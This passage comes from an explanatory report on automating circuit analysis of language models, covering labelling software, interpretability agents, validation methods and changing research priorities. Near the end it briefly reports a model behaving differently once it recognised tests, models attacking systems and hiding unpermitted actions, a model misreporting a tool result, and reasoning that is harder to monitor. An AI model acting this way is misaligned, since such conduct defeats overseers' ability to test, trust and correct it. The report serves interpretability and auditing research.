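| Products | 132 | 50.0% | 1.1% |
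| Paintings | 56 | 16.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled figures again come from the best of several attempts. With a single fixed combination and strength, the success rate for US states was 31.4%, compared with 4.6% for randomly chosen features. For books it was only 6.7%, compared with zero. The difference for paintings could be due to chance.

The software failed most clearly when the prompt's language changed. Birardi ran it on the French prompt "le contraire de 'petit' est" ("the opposite of 'small' is") with English test prompts. Its list of function words contained no French, so it couldn't recognise "est" or "de" and produced no usable groups. Adding French words and test prompts helped, although Birardi still called the first version unreliable in other languages. An analyst who knows French would hardly notice the difference between "is" and "est". The failure is easy to fix once someone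 sees it, but it shows how much the rules depend on choices a person made for one kind of prompt.

### What a person still decides

All three systems automate labelling and grouping, and ADAG also includes its own tracing. The analyst still has to choose the prompts, and each system adds some decisions that an analyst working by hand would make along the way.

| | Patel and colleagues | ADAG | Probe prompting |
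|---|---|---|---|
| Stages automated | 4 and 5 | 2 to 5 | 4 and 5 |
| Evidence for labels | Text examples and promoted tokens | What activates a cluster and what it promotes | Activity on test prompts |
| What a person decides | Pruning threshold; instructions on what makes a good group | Set of related prompts; cut-off for neurons; number of clusters | Influence threshold; concept list; list of small words; cut-offs for roles |
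| Models tested | Gemma-2-2B | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B | Gemma-2-2B |
| Prompts tested | One or two sentences, mostly facts, grammar and sums | Capitals, sums and medical advice | Short factual prompts |
| Cost or time reported | 5 to 60 cents per graph | 10,000 sums traced in six hours | 14 to 24 minutes per prompt |

Users can make many of these decisions once for a whole family of prompts. For example, after choosing a threshold and a number of clusters for one set of questions about capitals, a user can run thousands more with the same settings. But in an audit covering 500 different behaviours, someone might have to revisit the decisions 500 times.

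Nobody seems to have run the three systems on the same graphs, so it's hard to say which is best. For a single short prompt, Patel and colleagues' method is the easiest to use and needs the fewest resources. ADAG suits an investigator who has many versions of a prompt and wants to know why the model treats them differently. Probe prompting seems most useful for a handful of features that the other methods label badly.

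The largest model tested was also well below frontier scale, at 32 billion parameters, and the longest prompts were a few sentences. Larger models might even be easier to label, since the Qwen3 circuit was cleaner, but one example is weak evidence.

### Accurate labels that miss the mechanism

A label written from text examples predicts when a feature is active, but not the weights of its links, which could be large, close to zero or negative. Two features might be active on exactly the same words, so the same label would fit both. Text detection would give that label a perfect score for each feature, even if one makes the answer more likely and the other makes it less likely.

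Patel and colleagues found a fuller version of this problem in arithmetic. Earlier work had shown that language models add numbers by two parallel routes, one that handles single digits exactly and one that estimates the answer's rough size. Patel's team ran their software on about 200 addition prompts to see whether its groups would reveal these routes.

They didn't. For 114 + 405, the software produced groups like "plus sign" and groups for particular digits. Other groups had names like "year digits" and "digits and currency". A language model then sorted the names of all 1,885 groups by what they described:

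| What the group's name describes | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A token in the prompt, such as a digit | 1,228 | 65% |
| A tendency to output numbers | 542 | 29% |
| A step in the arithmetic | 12 | 1% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

The groups still did well on the standard tests, scoring 87% for feature detection and 70% for text detection on 20 of these graphs, far better than guessing. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything about how the model works. For example, a group called "year digits" may well contain features that are active on years, but the useful fact on this prompt is what those features do with the numbers being added.

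Automated labelling and grouping probably falls short partly because it uses too little evidence. In ordinary text, a feature that helps to add numbers will mostly appear in dates, prices and page numbers, and five snippets won't show that it responds to the final digit. The grouping step also ignores which token a feature is active on, which layer it is in and what it links to, all of which people use when they read a graph. Patel and colleagues think better instructions and more context could fix this, which seems plausible, but they haven't shown it.

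ADAG did better on addition, most likely because it could compare 10,000 sums. For 18 + 24, it found a cluster labelled "sums near 42", which is active when the answer is around 40 or 140, and another that is active when the answer is even. Switching off the even cluster brought 41 and 43 into the model's five most likely answers, which is consistent with its label. But the effect was small, and the top answer stayed 42 when any single cluster was removed or doubled. ADAG also labelled one cluster in this circuit "first operand 86", although the first operand was 18.

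Other labels from ADAG conflict with what the clusters do. In Qwen3, removing a cluster labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" from the Dallas question cut the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1%. In their text, Arora and colleagues describe it as a broad cluster for capitals, which fits this result much better than the label does.

In the harmful-advice study, switching off a cluster labelled "medication safety deflection" reduced the share of harmful replies from 28% to zero, though the label suggests that the cluster protected the user. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the share to 56%. Someone who trusted the labels and tried to make the model safer by strengthening the first cluster and removing the second would probably have made it less safe.

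Birardi and Paulo had the same problem with groups of features. Their "Kansas" group could make the model talk about Kansas, but the model named Hutchinson instead of the capital, Topeka. They also amplified the "company" features for Oculus, hoping to get the name of its founder, Palmer Luckey, but the model's most likely next word was "Rift", the company's headset. They suspect that these features represented the product rather than the company.

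Interventions exposed all of these mistakes, which is a good reason to keep running them on automatically labelled graphs. They are much less likely to expose a label that is true but too coarse. Suppressing a group called "digits", for example, would almost certainly change the model's answer to 114 + 405, which would appear to support the label.

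## Cutting the hours that remain

Suppose software did all of the labelling and grouping, instantly. If those two stages take up 70% of a two-hour analysis, the analyst still has 36 minutes of work left. Checking the software's output might add 15 minutes, making 51 in total, and the analyst would get through about 2.4 times as many prompts as before. In general, if an analysis takes T minutes by hand, software removes a share s of that time, and checking adds c minutes, then

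gain = T / ((1 − s) × T + c)

The 70% and the 15 minutes are assumptions. At a minute per feature, labelling 34 to 80 features would take 28% to 67% of the two hours, and grouping them would take more time, so 70% is plausible but far from certain. The table shows the gain for other values.

| Share automated | Minutes of other work left | Gain with no checking | Gain with 15 minutes of checking | Gain with 30 minutes of checking |
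|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 70% | 36 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 12 | 10 | 4.4 | 2.9 |

Checking matters more as automation improves. With 90% of the work automated, 15 minutes of checking takes longer than everything else the analyst does.

These gains also leave out testing. If 25% of attempts succeed, each attempt takes two hours, and testing each success takes two more, an explained prompt takes 10 hours. Cutting each attempt to 51 minutes reduces the total to 5.4 hours, less than a twofold gain, and raises testing's share of the time from a fifth to more than a third.

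### Letting software pick the prompts

Analysts could save time by opening only the graphs they are likely to learn from. Patel and colleagues tried this with 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia. Their software annotated a graph for each passage, and GPT-5.4, a more capable OpenAI model, scored the results from 1 to 10 on five criteria. These included whether the graph contained a concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer, and whether the mechanism would surprise a knowledgeable person. The researchers used the scores to select 10 graphs, reviewed those by hand, and found two of interest.

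Given one of the two prompts, "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", Gemma-2-2B continued with "Fork". Groups of features for rivers and streams were active, although the prompt doesn't mention water. When the researchers let the model keep writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may already have been planning to name a river. Suppressing the river features would be a natural next test. The other prompt was about a film that won an Academy Award, and its graph had separate feature groups for several award categories active at once.

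Assuming a person can skim a labelled graph in five minutes, skimming all 1,000 would take 83 hours, and skimming the 10 selected by the filter would take 50 minutes. Comparing against the 2,000 hours needed to read all 1,000 by hand, at two hours each, would exaggerate what the filter saved, because the software had already labelled the graphs. The labelling cost roughly $50, not including the scoring.

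The filter's value depends on how many of the other 990 graphs were interesting, which can't be inferred from the two finds. If one graph in 100 is interesting, someone skimming at random would need over eight hours per find, compared with 25 minutes with the filter. If one in 10 is interesting, random skimming would take only 50 minutes per find, and the filter would have missed about 98 graphs. An analyst could narrow this down by reading a random sample of the rejects. Finding nothing in 59 of them, about five hours' work, would make it unlikely that more than 5% were interesting, though that could still mean about 50 missed graphs.

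Before scoring, Patel and colleagues kept only passages where the model's top guess was the true next word, its confidence was at most 80%, and the word wasn't a function word such as "the". These rules are sensible ways to avoid dull graphs, but they remove many prompts an auditor would want. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the Dallas prompt with 98% confidence, so that prompt would fail the confidence rule. Lindsey and colleagues' graph for "And", the first word of the reward-seeking rhyme, would fail the function-word rule. Every case in which the model says something false would fail the first rule.

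The scoring model also depends on the labels. A graph for addition whose groups have names like "plus sign" and "year digits" looks uninteresting, even if the features in those groups do something interesting. The scoring instructions use discoveries from the Claude study as examples of what to look for, which probably helps the model find similar results but may make it worse at recognizing new kinds.

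### Reading fewer nodes

Tighter pruning is the easiest way to give an analyst less to read, but it has limits. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues compared two ways of getting a small graph for GPT-2: training the transcoder to use fewer features, and pruning more afterwards. Combining the two gave better graphs than relying entirely on either one. They suggest training a transcoder that uses 5 to 10 times as many features as the analyst wants to see, then pruning the excess.

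Another approach is to skip the transcoder. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose "are" rather than "is" after a plural subject. When they kept only the 200 or so most influential neurons and set the others to their average activity, they reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Earlier work, which measured the combined output of each MLP layer instead of its individual neurons, needed circuits about 100 times larger.

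Two hundred neurons is still a lot to read, and there are many more links between them. On the same task, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 links to reproduce 80% of the preference. For the Dallas question, their software found 257 neurons, and they picked out 23 by hand that fell into the same kinds of groups as Claude's features. Reading all 257 would take over four hours at a minute each. They say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Using raw neurons avoids training a transcoder, but it probably doesn't save much analyst time.

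Models trained to have sparse weights give by far the smallest circuits.

| Source | Model | Task | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Dallas | 42 features at a 40% threshold |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Verb agreement | About 200 neurons |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Dallas | 257 neurons, 23 chosen by hand |
| Gao and colleagues | Small weight-sparse model | Closing quotation marks | 12 nodes, 9 links |
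| Gao and colleagues | Small weight-sparse model | Closing nested lists | 7 nodes, 4 links |

The quotation-mark circuit would take 12 minutes to read at a minute per node, yet Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each circuit, including testing. Once a circuit is small, analysts seem to spend nearly all their time working out what it does and checking their explanation, so shrinking it further would save very little time.

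Gao and colleagues estimate that these models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. The team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists unstable training and poor scaling as the method's main drawbacks.

Gao and colleagues suggest building a sparse model that covers only one important behaviour of a larger model, such as deception or refusal. In a simple version of this, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. A similar test on a different coding task had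 a weaker effect.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, work directly on a model that already exists. They replace a table of weights W with the product of two tables, A and B, that consist mostly of zeros:

W ≈ A × B

Each unit between A and B then reads from only a few inputs and writes to only a few outputs. The method uses less than 1% of the data needed to train a transcoder of similar accuracy, and its circuits had fewer links for the same performance. Yan and colleagues replaced only one table in a model with 27 billion parameters. They have replaced all the attention and MLP tables only in GPT-2 Small, which is more than 200 times smaller. They counted units and links but did not measure reading time, so it is unknown how much time the method saves an analyst.

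All of these methods make successful graphs quicker to read, but an auditor would usually gain more if a larger share of graphs succeeded. Sparse attention might help with this. The survey describes training methods that make each attention head attend to only a few specific tokens, with little loss of performance. These methods could yield successful graphs for some of the prompts that fail because the interesting step happens in the attention layers. However, someone would first have to fine-tune the model and then show that the altered model still works in the same way.

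### Reusing earlier work

A feature has the same text examples and connection weights on every prompt, so an analyst can store its label and reuse it. Suppose a feature appears in 50 graphs, a careful label takes three minutes, and checking that a stored label fits a new prompt takes 20 seconds. Labelling the feature from scratch each time would take 150 minutes, while reusing the label would take about 19. A database of labels that people have checked would be much more valuable than one of labels written by software, which cost around a tenth of a cent each.

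Even a correct label may leave out what the analyst needs. In the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that both respond to the word "green" and promote similar words. Both were active when they asked a model for the colour of grass, but the answer changed, from "Green" to "Red", only when they suppressed the second. The effects differed because the first feature mostly drives later features for colour codes in software, while the second mostly drives features for naming colours, including one for saying "green".

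They then made 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random ordering would give about 0.5.

| Information given about each feature | Score (lower is better) |
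|---|---|
| Text examples | 0.457 |
| Text examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Text examples and later features it drives | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Claude did barely better than chance with the text examples and promoted tokens that analysts normally rely on. A database should therefore store each feature's usual downstream connections as well as its label. But 0.355 is still far from 0, so stored information can suggest which features to test, but analysts still need to run the tests.

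The joint review also proposes merging graphs from many prompts into one picture of a behaviour. This would work best if the same parts appeared across prompts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, checked this for six tasks in five small models, with 1,000 examples per task. They defined a prompt's circuit as the most influential 10% of the model's neurons, and a task's circuit as the neurons that appear in at least half of its prompts' circuits. The shared neurons typically made up only about 4% of each prompt's circuit. In the one model where they tried features from sparse autoencoders, the shared portion was only slightly larger.

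A circuit containing 10% of a model's neurons is so large that even a 4% overlap is more than anyone wants to read by hand. In the smallest case, the circuit would have about 23,000 neurons, of which around 900 would be shared. Switching off the shared neurons usually hurt performance on the task far more than switching off a random set of the same size. A merged graph could therefore capture an important common core while missing most of what happens on any particular prompt.

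The most ambitious form of reuse would be to explain each part of a model once, for every prompt. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) and a closely related conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, attempt this for single weights in sparse models. Software writes an explanation of what a weight does across the full range of training text, and nobody has to choose a behaviour first. If these explanations prove accurate, an analyst could look them up for each new question. For now, this approach requires a sparse model.

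### Agents that run the tests

A language model working as an agent can also propose explanations and test them. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built an agent called HYVE that studies one part of a circuit at a time. It writes code to observe the part, proposes a role for it, and designs an intervention whose result should differ depending on whether the proposal is right. If the proposal fails, HYVE tries another.

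To score the agent, the researchers needed circuits with known answers. They used 84 small models that other researchers had built from short programs and then retrained to resemble ordinary networks. One of these models calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". One part marks each "x" and another averages the marks. HYVE had to choose each part's role from five types, describe the role in words, and work out what the whole model does.

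| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct type of role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of the description (maximum 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Always choosing the most common role would be right 44% of the time, so the 79% is less impressive than it looks. The written descriptions, which an auditor would actually use, scored much lower. The stronger models usually started from reasonable hypotheses, and most failures came later, from incomplete test plans, broken code or hypotheses they never resolved. On a real circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, Claude explained 8 of 10 parts correctly, and GPT-5.4 got 6 right and 3 partly right.

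In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce six published circuit analyses with an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent used its tools about 14 times for each part, and its explanations matched the human ones fairly well. But it did no better than the same model given a fixed set of results and asked to answer in one step. The extra experiments, the part of the process that would replace a human tester, apparently added little.

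This may be partly because the agent didn't always need experiments. Haklay and colleagues found signs that Claude had memorised the published answer to at least one task and could guess others from superficial clues. The human answers weren't fully reliable either. Earlier researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but in a check on 150 new texts it attended mostly to that token only 42% of the time.

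In both studies, the researchers gave the agent a circuit that people or software had already found. The agents explained attention heads and whole MLP layers, which are much larger units than the features in an attribution graph. So these success rates don't measure how often an agent would explain, from start to finish, how a model processes an arbitrary prompt.

A simple calculation still shows how much time an 80% success rate might save. Suppose a person takes four hours to annotate and test a prompt, an agent gets it right 80% of the time, and checking its work takes 15 minutes. If the check catches every mistake and the person redoes those prompts by hand, the average analyst time per prompt is 15 + 0.2 × 240 = 63 minutes. If the check catches only half of the mistakes, the average drops to 39 minutes but one explanation in ten is wrong, so judging the system by analyst hours alone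 would favor the worse check.

### Will better agents remove the need for analysts?

The agents in these studies used models that are now out of date. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task AI can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take, is doubling about every 3.6 months. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. The times reported for experts to analyse a single prompt, or one of OpenAI's sparse circuits, are well under 27 hours.

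Much of circuit analysis also resembles the tasks METR uses to test AI agents. Writing an intervention, searching for the right strength and running it on 100 prompts are coding tasks, and a script can check whether the answer changed as predicted. Agents will probably take over most of this work soon, if they haven't already.

Deciding whether an explanation is the right one is harder to score, and results from the research group Epoch AI suggest caution. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

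These habits are bad for circuit analysis. An agent that stopped at its first explanation of the chocolate soup would have blamed the hidden goal, which was only a minor cause. If models favour their own work, a second copy of the same model is also a poor checker.

METR's and Epoch's findings are compatible, because an agent could do a day's worth of well-defined experiments and still choose the wrong ones. Over the next year or so, analysts will most likely run far fewer tests themselves and spend most of their time deciding what to test and whether to believe the result. At the current rate of progress, any forecast beyond that is little more than a guess.

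### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Their standard analysis found brain activity that seemed related to the people's emotions, because they had run so many statistical comparisons that some came out positive by chance. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on the insides of AI models has a similar problem.

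Researchers took an untrained version of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and trained a simple classifier on its internal activity. The classifier predicted better than chance whether a review was positive, presumably because even a random network passes on some information about which words are in a sentence. Other researchers have found readable-looking features in random networks using sparse autoencoders, and plausible circuits using methods that include interventions. Attribution graphs are built with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders, so there is little reason to assume that they avoid this problem.

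A further difficulty is that several explanations may fit a trained network equally well. Models often have backup routes, so an analyst can find one circuit that produces the answer when another would have done so too. Li and Subramani ran two respected circuit-finding methods on the same tasks. For a given task, the methods agreed on only 16% of the neurons that either one selected, and on 23% of the attention heads and MLP layers. The choice of method mattered more than the choice of task, since one of the methods gave circuits for different tasks that overlapped by 56% at the level of heads and layers.

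Méloux and colleagues make an exception for exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. An analyst can use a graph to get ideas without ruling out every alternative explanation, but an auditor who tells a developer why a model ignored an instruction needs to rule them out.

### Cheap ways to check

Random controls need hardly any analyst time. Suppose that suppressing a "Texas" group changes the model's answer. Software can suppress 20 random groups of the same size, at the same strength, and count how many have at least as large an effect. If k of them do, the chance of seeing a result this strong when the group is nothing special is about

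p = (k + 1) / (20 + 1)

With k = 0, this is 4.8%, just under the usual 5% threshold. Other controls compare the result with a partly randomised copy of the model, and Méloux and colleagues note that several of these need only a single run or less. But a large audit would need more than 20 random groups. At a 5% threshold, an audit that tested 200 worthless explanations would accept about 10 of them by chance. To keep the risk of accepting any at 5%, it would need 3,999 random groups for each explanation, which would take only computer time.

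Beating random groups is a weak test, because a group might be important for nearly everything the model does. Li and Subramani found this problem with circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers. On most tasks, removing the task's circuit did more damage than removing a random set of components. But with one of their two methods, removing a different task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. A good control for the "Texas" group would therefore include groups from unrelated prompts.

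Predictions about new prompts are a stronger test, provided the analyst writes them down before running anything. Goel and colleagues thought that their first "green" feature was really about colour codes, so suppressing it should change the answer to a question about the code for green. When they suppressed it, the model gave the code for blue instead. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that unmatched brackets in a comment would make their model close a simple list with two brackets. If a wrong explanation would predict each result correctly half the time, it has about a 3% chance of getting five right in a row. Writing five predictions might take 10 minutes.

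Neither check measures how often the whole process goes wrong. To estimate this, an auditor can pick some finished explanations at random and have an expert redo them by hand without seeing the original answers. Including a few circuits with known answers would also help, because experts make mistakes too. If 20 out of 20 explanations hold up, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, but if 59 out of 59 do, it is probably below 5%.

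These spot audits add less time per explanation when they cover more explanations. At four hours each, redoing 20 of the small audit's 200 explanations would take 80 hours, or 24 minutes per explanation. With 10 minutes for predictions, checking would take 34 minutes instead of the 15 assumed earlier, and the gain from automated labelling and grouping would fall from 2.4 to 1.7. In the large audit, redoing 59 of the 25,000 explanations would add 34 seconds per explanation, and the gain would be about 2.6.

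Automation therefore looks best for large audits, but a low average error rate could hide a behaviour for which nearly every explanation is wrong. To show separately for each of the 500 behaviours that the error rate is below 5%, an expert would have to redo most of the 50 explanations for each one.

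## Whether analyst time is the main limit

Saving analysts' time helps circuit analysis only if their time is the main limit, and researchers disagree about whether it is. The teams that wrote the labelling software treat human reading as the main limit. Their cost figures support this view, since the software labels and groups a graph for 5 to 60 cents, while the same work can take a person hours.

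Anthropic's view in 2025 was more mixed. Along with its estimate of a few hours per prompt, it warned of two problems that reading the graphs faster would not fix: the method captured only a fraction of Claude's computation, even on short, simple prompts, and some of the mechanisms in the graphs might be artefacts of the tools.

If analysis took no time, the large audit would no longer need 200,000 hours, but at a yield of 25%, three out of four graphs would still end without a satisfying explanation. An analyst with unlimited time would explain some of those by continuing where a busy one gives up. But some graphs don't contain the step that matters, so reading them for longer wouldn't reveal it. Analyst time is the main limit only if most failures come from giving up, and nobody seems to have counted how many do.

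### What a graph leaves out

An analyst working back from the output along the strongest links sometimes reaches an error node. Error nodes have no incoming links, so the analyst can't trace that path any further.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how much the features miss by running a replacement model without corrections. Their best version for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time, on text where the original was right but less than 80% confident. Small errors in early layers feed into later layers and grow.

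Adding the error nodes makes the replacement model match the real model exactly, but only for the prompt being studied. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near a single point. For example, the line y = 2x − 1 touches the curve y = x² at x = 1 and is still close at x = 1.1, where the values are 1.2 and 1.21, but at x = 3 the line gives 5 and the curve gives 9. Similarly, a replacement model can give the right answer to the Dallas question, but changing a feature can still affect it differently from the real model. In their intervention tests, the effects on the two models were mostly similar, with some deviations.

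A replacement model that imitates the original more closely doesn't necessarily give a better graph. Lindsey and colleagues report in their joint review that extra training brought the replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's but didn't increase the share of influence that passed through readable features.

Features can also misrepresent the computation they do capture. The evidence that models store numbers along a helix is the best example. A helix is a circle stretched out along a line, so the position along the line can record a number's rough size while the position around the circle records something like its last digit. As a simplified illustration, give each digit an angle of 36° times its value. To find the last digit of 57 + 39, add the angles for 7 and 9:

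252° + 324° = 576° = 360° + 216°

If the ten digits are spaced evenly around a circle, 216° stands for 6, the last digit of 96. Adding the angles of two digits gives the last digit of their sum, and this one rule handles all 100 pairs. A transcoder can get the same results from a table of separate features, each covering certain pairs. Its training doesn't favor the circle because, as Lindsey and colleagues explain, it rewards preserving the information in the model's activity but not its geometry.

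Spending another ten hours on that graph wouldn't reveal the circle, because the nodes are already entries in the table. Comparing prompts for many related sums might reveal it, so analyst time is still part of the problem. Lindsey and colleagues also suggest training new kinds of replacement models that keep the relationships between inputs.

There is a similar doubt about how models find rhymes. For "bent", they seem to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with features for the rhyme itself. Lindsey and colleagues can't yet tell whether the model really pools several rough rules or the transcoder has split one mechanism into pieces.

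### Extending the graphs to attention

Attribution graphs treat the model's attention patterns as fixed, so they can't show what influenced those patterns. In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the word "National" had almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main effect was on the attention patterns.

Researchers have since found a way to explain attention with features. An attention head decides how much to draw on an earlier token by comparing a "query" from the current token with a "key" from the earlier one. If features make up both, the score is a sum over pairs:

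attention score = sum of q(i) × k(j) × m(i, j)

Here q(i) is the activity of feature i at the current token, k(j) is the activity of feature j at the earlier token, and m(i, j) is how strongly this head matches the two. A negative m means the pair reduces the head's attention to the earlier token.

In Anthropic's study of multiple-choice questions with a statement of harmful intent, a refusal feature on the query side and features for harmful phrases on the key side together lowered the attention score of the correct answer. The heads that normally pick out the answer therefore attended elsewhere. An ordinary graph would have left out this step, so more time studying the graph would not have revealed it.

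This is good evidence that better methods can make analysis succeed on some prompts where it had failed, but they also give people more to read. At Claude 3.5 Haiku's average of 235 active features per token, one attention head comparing two tokens involves 235 × 235 = 55,225 feature pairs. Software can discard nearly all of them, but someone still has to interpret the rest. As of the 2025 joint review, nobody had reproduced the attention extension on open models, and the attention nodes Neuronpedia has since added don't show what share of failures the extension would fix.

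### Two teams change their priorities

Even a faithful graph may not be worth the effort. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described how the company's interpretability team had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team now picks safety problems on which it can measure its progress.

The team was disappointed with what ambitious work had achieved, including its own. Most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, large models acting as agents in complex environments and reasoning at length. Models also compensate when a researcher disables one of their parts, which makes the results of interventions harder to interpret. The team saw no sign that the approximation errors of sparse autoencoders and similar methods would go away, or that models designed to be readable would become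 cheap enough for frontier use. Several of these complaints are about fidelity, and none is about the time needed to read a graph.

The team also thought it had been measuring the wrong thing. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how accurately they reproduced a model's activity with few features. But nobody knew what a given error meant for understanding the model. Testing them on practical tasks was more informative. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders did help researchers discover things they hadn't thought to look for.

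Google DeepMind's main example is an Anthropic audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern of activity representing this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They found the pattern by comparing the model's activity on a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on this method. Google DeepMind therefore advises starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and trying complicated ones only when those fail.

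That example is about changing a model's behaviour, and it doesn't show how the model recognised the tests or used that information. A developer deciding whether to trust a test score may not care. But when Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's result as 491, the question was which route had led to the number, and a graph could show that.

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic objected that planning for impact within ten years steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects more specifically that work on a model's internals has to compete with methods that avoid the overhead of studying them. It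 argues that the projects that survive are the ones that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model better.

Judging research by performance on tasks does risk neglecting understanding, but the older measures did little to ensure it either. A team can reduce reconstruction error for a year without explaining anything. Google DeepMind's proposal also allows tasks that test understanding directly, such as finding a small change to a prompt that stops a model from deceiving.

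Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had aimed mainly to fully understand a model's mechanisms. It now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at different levels of abstraction.

One reason is that reading what models write may soon catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, so developers need to investigate particular incidents and explain them to the public. Lindsey also says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms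 has proven difficult, while translating internal activity into text is going well.

These reasons concern urgency and what has worked, not analyst hours. They also aren't reasons to avoid tracing circuits. Finding the root cause of one strange action is close to what attribution graphs are for, so the change could increase demand for good graphs even as fewer people try to map whole models.

### The case for reading neurons directly

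Attribution graphs rely on transcoders because researchers thought that ordinary neurons were too tangled to read. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most of them are readable. If so, researchers could skip the transcoder and its error nodes. They could also have agents run experiments on the real network at a scale no human team could manage.

Much of the old evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. One famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed unrelated. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape common to both.

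The last layer of InceptionV1 was worse, with almost no readable neurons. Cammarata made architectural improvements like those in newer models, without changing the model's size or training data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. The essay attributes the original difficulty to an architecture that made deep layers learn badly and to weak tools.

Cammarata also trained versions of the model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one might have several for different kinds of car. This is probably the essay's best evidence, because it contradicts the usual theory that neurons take on unrelated jobs when a network runs out of room. Under that theory, small networks should have the most neurons with unrelated jobs.

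For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

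Many apparent exceptions may come from neurons gradually extending what they detect to related text. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron detected unrelated things.

The 90% figure depends on the researcher's judgement about how much weight to give weak activity and what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the number is only a rough guide.

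Other researchers were less impressed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the argument little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

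Hilton's point and Cammarata's could both be right. Someone could understand every word in a book's index without knowing how the plot works.

Patel and colleagues' software was much worse at labelling neurons than transcoder features, which is also evidence against the view that neurons are readable. But they tested it on Gemma-2-2B, a small older model, and relied on the kind of simple text examples that Cammarata considers a poor guide.

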